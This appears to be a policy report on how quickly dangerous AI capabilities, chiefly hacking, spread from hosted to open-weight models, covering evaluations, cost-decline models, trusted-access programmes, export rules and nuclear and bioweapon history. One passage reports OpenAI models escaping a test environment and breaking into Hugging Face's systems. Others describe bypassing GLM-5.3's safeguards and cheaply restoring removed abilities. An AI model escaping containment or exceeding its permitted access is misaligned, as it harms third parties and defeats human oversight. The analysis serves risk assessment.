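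Other tests give a longer lag for the same model. Epoch's hacking index gives a lag of six to seven months, which counted back from August would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test without matching it overall. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security reports that Irregular first saw hosted models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

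Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about free competitors, so the longer estimates from independent groups should carry weight. But someone planning to repair a hospital's software would be unwise to count on having eight months when one plausible measure gives four or five.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much detail a single estimate can leave out. The institutes published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights. The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, and the highest stage is making the browser run code of the attacker's choice.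 The second test simulated an attack on a company's network, in which the model had to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to the highest stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

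K3 was the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested, but it was far behind the hosted models, especially on the last stage of an exploit. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two hosted models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that K3 could complete the attack but is only weak evidence of how often it would.

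If the true success rate were 10% per attempt, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would help less against a real company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone had already given it access.

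Some practitioners objected that the evaluation underestimated K3. Each attempt at the network attack ended after 100 million tokens, and K3 uses a lot of tokens to think through a problem. One critic suspected that K3 often ran out of tokens before it got stuck. The limit also counted text that K3 reread from earlier in the attempt, so he estimated that it was equivalent to about 5 million tokens in other evaluations. AISI had conceded in its study of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tuned its setup to them.

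Token limits can affect a score. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the length of task GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But GPT-5.3 Codex is a hosted model, and a higher limit would help K3's rivals too, so the lag would shrink only if K3 gained more than they did. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold on its separate tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same hosted ones. Nobody has published a rerun of K3's network attack with a higher limit, and the limit in that test does not explain K3's weakness at exploits, which was measured in a different test.

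The joint evaluation does not give the lag in months. According to The Decoder, the scores fit AISI's earlier range of four to seven months. The gap on ExploitBench may also have closed quickly, since Moonshot reported 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later, though the setups may have differed.

### The missing estimate for biology

No one seems to have published a comparable estimate for biological misuse, and AISI says its results for hacking can't be applied to other abilities. By December 2025, AISI had found that the best models outperformed researchers with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If its general lag of four to eight months also held for biology, open-weight models would have reached that level between April and August 2026, but no published test shows whether they did.

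The biology lag could be shorter than the general one, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use. It could also be longer if open-weight models fall further behind on practical troubleshooting, as they do on long hacking tasks. Models trained on proteins and genomes may have almost no lag, since many of the leading ones are open-weight from the start.

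Measuring the lag for biological abilities would not be especially hard. A government institute could run the same private tests on each new open-weight model and on the previous year's hosted models, as AISI does for hacking. It could publish the lag while keeping the questions secret. Until somebody does this, decisions about biological safeguards rest on lags measured for other abilities.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

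The first developer to reach a capability has to pay for failed experiments and often uses far more computing power than necessary. Later developers know the capability is achievable. They can use better training methods, cheaper chips and published research, and can start from an open-weight model.

Suppose that the first model with a capability costs C to build, that someone who wants the capability has a budget of B, and that the cost of building an equally capable model falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is C / g^t. The capability comes within reach when this equals B, which happens after

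T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years. For a model that first cost $100 million and a buyer with $100,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. How long that takes depends heavily on g.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Delay (T) | Comparison that gives a similar value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | Training GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3: at least 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.9 years | Training GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B: 6 to 9 |
| 16 | 2.5 years | Price of running Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: about 15 |
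| 60 | 1.7 years | None close; GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 give about 170 |

The comparisons in the last column are rough calculations from figures published by Epoch and AISI. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of the computing power of GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. This implies the computing power needed to match a given model fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the true figure should be higher because DeepSeek-V3 was also a better model. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a factor of about six a year measured from GPT-4's first release, or about nine measured from that version.

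The value of about 15 comes from the prices of running two models released four months apart. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and calculated $6.12 for the later model, GLM-5.2. That is a 2.5-fold drop in four months, equivalent to about 15-fold in a year. These prices are an uncertain guide to the cost of building a model, because they measure the cost of running one and depend on each company's profit margin.

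Comparisons over short periods can suggest implausibly fast progress. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing power by Epoch's estimate. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall about 170-fold in a year. But Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and K2.5's developers may simply have avoided waste that OpenAI had accepted in order to be first, a saving that can be made only once. Similarly, AISI found that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5 five months earlier, a 45-fold difference.

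Values between 3 and 16 therefore have some support over periods of a year or more, while 60 is better treated as a fast scenario. These calculations leave out the costs of salaries, data and failed experiments, which may fall more slowly than the cost of computing. The formula also applies to general ability, and the cost of a specific dangerous skill could fall at a different rate.

The delay depends less on the buyer's budget than on g, because the budget enters through a logarithm. An organisation with $10 million, a hundred times as much, would still wait 2.1 years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60. Falling costs also increase the number of developers who could publish a dangerous model, which makes it harder to ensure that none of them does. At g = 6, a developer with $10 million could match a $100 million model after about 15 months.

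### The fastest of several routes

Few attackers need to build a model, because they can obtain the capability in other ways. Someone may publish an open-weight model that has it, or steal the weights of one that does. A less advanced developer may use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The capability becomes available by whichever route is fastest:

delay = the smallest of T(open release), T(falling cost), T(distillation) and T(theft)

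At present, open release is usually the fastest way for a capability to become widely available. Most estimates of the lag before open release are well under a year. By contrast, even at g = 60, a buyer with $100,000 would have to wait 20 months for a $100 million model to become affordable. For that to happen in six months, g would have to be a million. At g = 16, the model would still cost $25 million after six months.

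If every developer stopped publishing weights, falling costs would set an upper limit on the delay. In the example, the delay could then grow from about six months to between 1.7 and 6.3 years, provided that nobody stole or distilled the model first. The routes are also connected, because open-weight developers catch up partly as costs fall, and some may catch up faster by distilling hosted models.

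Distillation can save a lot of money. Suppose a developer buys a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The answers cost $50,000, which is very little compared with $100 million, though training on them costs more. If we also assume that distillation makes it ten times cheaper to match a model, the wait for costs to fall far enough would be 2.1 years shorter at g = 3 and about seven months shorter at g = 60.

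There is little evidence of how much distillation has shortened the lag. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder. He also alleged that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. If both allegations are true, the chips could have contributed as much to K3's progress as the copied answers did. K3 may be weak at exploits because Anthropic's filters kept attack techniques out of those answers, or because Moonshot had not yet tried to train that skill.

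If distillation shortens the lag, the lag should be longer for abilities that hosted models refuse to demonstrate, such as hacking, than for abilities that developers can copy. The general lag is four months, while Epoch measured six to seven months for hacking. But the general lag is six months under Epoch's stricter rule, so most of the difference may come from the method.

Distillation also needs access to the stronger model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench within five months. Z.ai probably did not teach GLM-5.3 to build exploits by copying thousands of answers from Mythos Preview, though it could have distilled other models. Stopping distillation might therefore slow general progress without adding many months to the lag for a skill found only in restricted models.

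Theft could reduce the lag to almost nothing, since the thief would have the original model. Nobody can predict the timing of a theft from a trend, because a single successful break-in is enough. But a stolen model would not be widely available at first. A government might keep it secret, while a criminal group might sell copies or publish it.

### What removal adds to the delay

The formula also shows when removing a dangerous ability from an open-weight model buys time. Let R be the cost of restoring the ability without the protection, and suppose that removal multiplies this cost by k. If the attacker can already afford R, removal adds

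extra delay = ln(kR/B) / ln(g)

years when kR is larger than B, and nothing otherwise. Here g is the yearly fall in the cost of restoring the ability, which may differ from the fall in the cost of building a whole model.

DETER made restoration about 20 times as demanding as filtering alone did. If that raised the cost from $1,000 to $20,000, it would not stop an attacker with $100,000, but it would delay one with $5,000 by 15 months at g = 3, nine at g = 6, six at g = 16 and four at g = 60. The increase delays only attackers whose budgets lie between the old cost and the new one. Stopping the attacker with $100,000 would require making restoration more than 100 times as expensive. A thousandfold increase would delay that attacker by about two years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60.

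Restoring a removed ability has cost less than $1,000, and often only tens of dollars, in the small models researchers have tested. The largest open-weight models are much more expensive to retrain. If cost rose in proportion to size, the roughly $50 training run on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $20,000 on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3. A removal method that made retraining twenty times more expensive would raise that to about $400,000, which is out of reach for someone with $100,000. These figures are rough because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes retraining cheaper, and because nobody has shown that a removal method can still raise the cost twentyfold at that size.

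These figures leave out the cost of finding suitable documents and expert help, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of computing. For a biological weapon, this cost could matter more than the cost of the training run. The computing cost is a better guide for hacking, where the training material is largely public.

If another developer publishes an equally capable model three months later with the dangerous ability intact, the extra delay is three months instead of the estimated 15.

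## Holding back access to models and weights

Open release is usually the fastest way for a capability to spread, so a developer can delay that spread by keeping the weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI host their strongest models, and in 2026 both limited who could use those models' most dangerous abilities. By that autumn, some Chinese developers that had usually published their weights were also withholding them.

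### What hosting makes possible

A developer that hosts a model can screen requests with a classifier, suspend accounts and correct a weak safeguard for every user at once. These measures can fail, and none of them work on weights that people run on their own computers.

To monitor users, a developer has to keep records of what they send. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its most capable restricted model, the company keeps these records for 30 days by default. That may deter a bank or hospital whose security files are sensitive. Anthropic plans to let such customers store the records on their own systems and run the automated checks there.

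Hosting also lets a developer offer the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas such as hacking and parts of biology. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Most scientists would hardly notice a loss this small, but the score is an average over many sciences and could hide a larger loss for virologists.

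### Who gets the full version

Developers call this arrangement trusted access. Anthropic began with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release generally. It offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and at first it chose who could join.

According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the twelve launch partners were Anthropic and eleven other large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Members could use the model only for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated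 $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, its announcement of the June expansion, Anthropic said it still would not release the model to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. It later developed the Fable models to bring similar general ability to the public.

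Security teams can now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. An update of 6 October to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three levels of access, and existing members move to one called Specialized Access. Biologists apply through a separate programme. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to Anthropic, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40.

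OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This level removes the classifiers that screen requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work and is meant for teams whose job includes building exploits or attacking systems with the owner's permission.

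OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, who have the classifiers removed. The difference was small because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, completed 95.0%.

GPT-5.6-Cyber was not consistently more skilled than the general model. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but the general model scored higher on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. The main advantage of Red access is therefore that the model will attempt the work.

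To join Daybreak, individuals and organisations must verify their identity, accept monitoring, make legal declarations and keep to approved uses. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes their accounts harder to take over.

OpenAI has used the programme for its more dangerous models too. In August it delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In its September launch announcement, OpenAI said that the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests and that vetted users would get looser safeguards through Daybreak. In November OpenAI began offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to select Red customers.

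### How long the restriction protects anyone

Glasswing's head start began to shrink within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so OpenAI could still refuse dangerous requests, but one company could no longer decide alone whether to withhold such abilities.

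Open-weight models are a more serious problem for trusted access. In the Vals test, a restricted Daybreak version of GPT-6 Sol scored 81%, against 73% for DeepSeek. Its lead came from the harder network. If the overall scores give both networks equal weight, DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the easier one, with about 78% to GPT-6 Sol's 75%. The easier network represented a single fictional company with a public website, and many real targets fit that description.

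DeepSeek was also much cheaper, at $2 to $3 in tokens per attempt compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, according to the Russian technology site The Geek. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, expects the low price to draw defenders towards open models too.

Vals tested only two simulated networks, and a model can meet most of the objectives without completing an attack. A second test in November had a similar result for a narrower skill, finding vulnerabilities. The security firm A Security planted vulnerabilities in new web applications, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models in the test. The DeepSeek model cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, while the cheapest of those five cost $9.54. These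 figures exclude the cost of part of the system, and the test did not include Mythos or OpenAI's specialised security models.

The best hosted models still seem to be well ahead on difficult targets. In December AISI described a simulated network called Zero Energy, built with stronger protections and no planned way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

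All three of those models are OpenAI's, so the test doesn't show how far behind open-weight models are. Irregular's tests give a rough indication. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a separate assessment with different scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

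How long restricting access helps therefore depends on the target. By November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, keeping the best models from the public gave little extra protection to ordinary, lightly defended networks, because attackers could download a model almost as good. It still protected well-defended networks, which only the newest hosted models seemed able to break into. If open-weight models keep improving at the measured rate, that protection may also last months rather than years.

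### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Attackers can download a nearly equivalent model, so what happens in the next few months depends heavily on the companies that publish such models. The leading ones are Chinese, and in November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that several had become more cautious. Alibaba had announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen has been one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Tencent and Moonshot had published their weights after trying to reduce the models' hacking ability.

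Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, Axios reported. Before release, it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Such a warning gives a few organisations time to make specific repairs. Two weeks is probably enough for some of them, but not for everyone. Mosk cites research that found flaws attackers were already using went unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 after someone detected the attack.

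The safeguards on GLM-5.3 seem to have added little protection once the weights were public. Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could bypass them, and the model did not refuse any of the attack tasks in Irregular's tests.

The companies had practical reasons to change course. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm. Withholding weights can also increase revenue, because a company can charge for a model that nobody else can run. Alibaba may therefore have been motivated as much by revenue as by safety, but either way its decision delays the spread of the model's abilities until another developer publishes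 an equally strong model.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government may require developers to hold back some models. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

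The licence requirement would apply to the weights and core private technology of a large model that crosses any of these limits:

| Limit | What it would catch, according to ChinaTalk |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations in training | No released Chinese model as of 20 October, since the largest used about a fifth as many |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
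| A place in the world's top ten | Potentially many models, because a high rank for performance, use, safety or training efficiency would count |

Reports differ on how widely these limits would apply. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* links them to models trained on "important data", which China defines broadly as data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. In ChinaTalk's reading, a model would be covered if it crossed any one limit. A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

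The draft stops short of banning open-weight models outright. A ministry spokesperson said that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Open-source AI development would qualify for automatic licensing, which lets a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that people abroad could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

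If publishing a new flagship model counts as open-source development, the licence may be little more than a formality. If officials also consider the model a tool for attacking infrastructure, they could use the ban to stop its release. The two are hard to separate because the strongest programming models are also among the best at hacking. ChinaTalk suggests that the rules on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property and those on hacking tools to protect the state, so the government may enforce them quite differently.

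The consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft. However, one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the 40 technologies in advance and to register exports already under way. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing a model openly, according to ChinaTalk.

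These interim rules did not prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, even though the model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the proposed limit. The draft may lead some companies to publish sooner, since a company that publishes before the rules are final can claim the exemption for technology that is already public.

### What American and European law can do

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. It wanted to keep the most advanced American models away from hostile states. The rule did not cover weights that companies chose to publish, and the government withdrew it that May.

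State laws do not fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them from releasing weights.

The federal government can act quickly against a hosted model. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, listed an American order in June 2026 that banned foreign persons from using two AI models. Its 6 July issue reported that the United States had withdrawn its export control order on Anthropic's core models. Anthropic's announcements show that Mythos 5 became unavailable and that the company then restored it for some American organisations with the government's approval.

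The European Union has broader powers over models offered in its market. Under its AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights. The largest Chinese models, which took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, would be covered. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

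A recall works for a hosted model and for copies that European companies offer to customers. It can't delete the weights from a private computer, and a criminal group has no reason to obey it. The power to order a recall is therefore most useful before release, if a developer tests the model properly or keeps it hosted to avoid a fine. A developer could also publish the weights elsewhere and tell Europeans not to use them, which would do little to stop a European attacker from downloading them.

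This problem affects any national rule. Suppose, using invented dates, that Chinese developers would publish a certain capability six months after it first appears, American developers after nine and European developers after fourteen. If only the United States forbids publication, the capability still spreads after six months. If only China forbids it, the spread is delayed by three months. If both do, it is delayed by eight. A rule therefore matters most in the country whose developers would publish first, and two countries acting together can gain more time than the sum of what each would gain alone.

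At present that country is usually China, so its draft could affect the lag more than any American control on weights. In June 2026, the month of the American order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Sivesind (2026), writing in *Alert*, presents this as exactly what American export controls were meant to prevent, because GLM-5.2 was close to a restricted Claude model at detecting vulnerabilities. It was much weaker at exploiting them, so the American restriction still had some value. But foreign users who could no longer get the American model had an obvious alternative.

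### Who loses access

Restrictions on a dual-use model also keep out people who would use it for legitimate purposes. OpenAI admits that the classifiers on its public models sometimes block legitimate defensive work, and Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse the records of the attack, but the hosted models they tried first refused. F5's *Chinese Open Weight AI Models* describes how they instead used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records inside the company. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the case to argue against banning Chinese models from the United States, since a ban would have denied Hugging Face this tool.

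Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI introduced the following month, may cover this kind of work, but only for organisations that have already been approved. A company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for approval, so ordinary defenders have to get trusted access before they need it. Many will never apply, and an open-weight model may be the only one that helps them.

The security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest for finding vulnerabilities in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*.

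Glasswing initially excluded independent security researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software companies. Mosk compared their work before and after the launch. A researcher who had previously studied only Glasswing members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Researchers were no less likely to be active after the launch. The excluded researchers lost part of their market to firms with a better tool, but the shift in their work benefited other companies' customers.

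Access is also unequal between countries. Anthropic does not serve companies under Chinese or Russian control, and the expanded Glasswing still reached only a small minority of countries. People elsewhere do benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw in Windows or the iPhone. Mosk compared Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms and found that access more than doubled the number of flaws members disclosed. But these repairs do not fix software that a local firm wrote for a small country's tax office. Nobody in Glasswing has a reason to check that code, and the local firm may not qualify for the best model.

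Such a country also depends on decisions made elsewhere. The American order of June cut off foreign users within days or weeks of a new model's release, and China's draft has already made Indian businesses uncertain about future Chinese models. Open weights protect against this, because the American or Chinese government can't take back a copy already running in India.

The other objection is that holding back Mythos Preview gave Anthropic, a private company, the power to decide which firms could find the flaws in their products first. It mostly chose very large American firms, some of which compete with firms that were left out, so a security advantage could become a commercial one. Mosk compares this to an export control imposed by a company. Anthropic has since opened applications and lowered the price, which answers part of the criticism. It could answer more by publishing its criteria,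 explaining rejections and letting an independent body hear appeals.

Supporters of restriction point out that a developer can widen access later but can't recall published weights. If Anthropic was too cautious in April, it could correct the mistake in June by admitting another 150 organisations. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction although he had no access himself. He thought the software industry needed time to repair the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, because he expected similar abilities to spread before long.

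This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but a company that profits from scarcity has little reason to end one. Developers could agree in advance to relax the restriction when open-weight models catch up, and test each new one against the abilities they withhold. Once a free model performs a task about as well, refusing to help vetted defenders with it achieves very little. Refusing the public may still deter unskilled attackers, who would find a hosted model easier to use than one they had to run on a rented machine. By that standard, OpenAI should already be giving GPT-6 Sol to many more defenders for work like that in the easier Vals network, while keeping the abilities that defeated Zero Energy for those it has vetted most carefully.

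## How earlier dual-use technologies spread

Some earlier dual-use technologies that governments and companies restricted stayed with a few owners for decades, while others spread within months. Their history can help in judging how long restrictions on AI might last, but only where the obstacle that slowed them would also slow the spread of an AI model.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945. The Arms Control Association dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, the first British one to 3 October 1952, the first French one to 13 February 1960 and the first Chinese one to 16 October 1964. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* gives the same years. The Soviet Union took just over four years to match the United States, and China took just over nineteen.

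Test dates are an imperfect record of how nuclear weapons spread, because a country can have the weapons without testing them, as most experts believe Israel does. Even so, they spread more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). In 1974 India became only the sixth country to carry out a nuclear test.

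According to Mian and von Hippel (2015), in *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, the largest obstacle to building nuclear weapons has always been making enough fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Both require large industrial plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs the fissile material to build it.

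American officials wanted to know how much protection they got from keeping the bomb's design secret. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a weapon that would give a small country significant military power. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden joined in 1965, a year before Pipkorn left. They could use only public sources and unclassified technical help, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could reveal an answer through facial expressions.

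Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen to design the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and thought they could have designed the simpler type much sooner. The laboratory eventually told them that their device would have produced an explosion of roughly the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

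Nobody built the weapon, so the assessment of the design was an expert judgement, not a test result. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers at Livermore found that the laboratory's own detailed calculations disagreed with some of the young physicists' figures, but censors removed most of the critique before its release. The physicists were also unusually able, and James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Still, Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the report as an official study that found essentially no secrets left in nuclear weapon design.

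The report also estimated that the plants needed to make the plutonium would typically cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, at 1960s prices, and would employ several hundred people. Design was therefore a small part of the job. A capable government could have repeated the design work at any time after the mid-1960s, yet India was the only new country to conduct a nuclear test in the next thirty years. The cost of fissile material explains only part of this, since many countries that could have afforded to make it chose not to, influenced by treaties and alliances.

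### Skill that plans leave out

A design on paper also leaves out much of what its readers need to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. A Physics Today article on how countries learn to build the bomb explains that this is knowledge people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot, so they can't pass it on through documents alone. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because most people who can do it could not write instructions that would let someone else ride at the first attempt.

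The physicists who started the American bomb project underestimated how much skill it would take. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

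In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project to copy the American bomb, even though several British scientists had helped to build it.

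These two cases can't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, describes a case in which material was not the problem. The American government set up Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory and gave its designers all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed badly, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The designers had chosen to try new materials and techniques, so their ambition was partly to blame. But they were well trained, worked in the same country and had full access to the secrets, and they still had to learn from failed tests.

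Dennis cites, with some caution, news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. He thinks this help hardly accelerated Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a weapon. The date of Pakistan's 1998 test can't confirm this, since a government may delay testing a working weapon for years for political reasons.

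Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme. It makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and slows the programme, which gives other governments time to respond. Mackenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Tacit knowledge can also stop being necessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique that laboratories use to copy DNA. At first, only a few gifted technicians could make it work. Manufacturers then built much of that skill into machines, and today a laboratory can buy one and train its staff to use it. The need for skill is therefore a weaker barrier than the need for material, because somebody may find a way to build the skill into a product and sell it.

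### Biological weapons

Biological weapons should be a harder test for the idea that skill matters, since many of the materials are cheaper and more common than plutonium. But Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that scientific information and expertise did not guarantee success even in the large American and Soviet programmes. Results also depended on how managers organised the work, whether specialists shared what they knew, and their social environment. In her later book of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

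She found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had plenty of money and members with scientific degrees. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but none is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attacks did kill people, which shows that the group had the will and the ability to organise a mass attack but could not make its biological weapons work.

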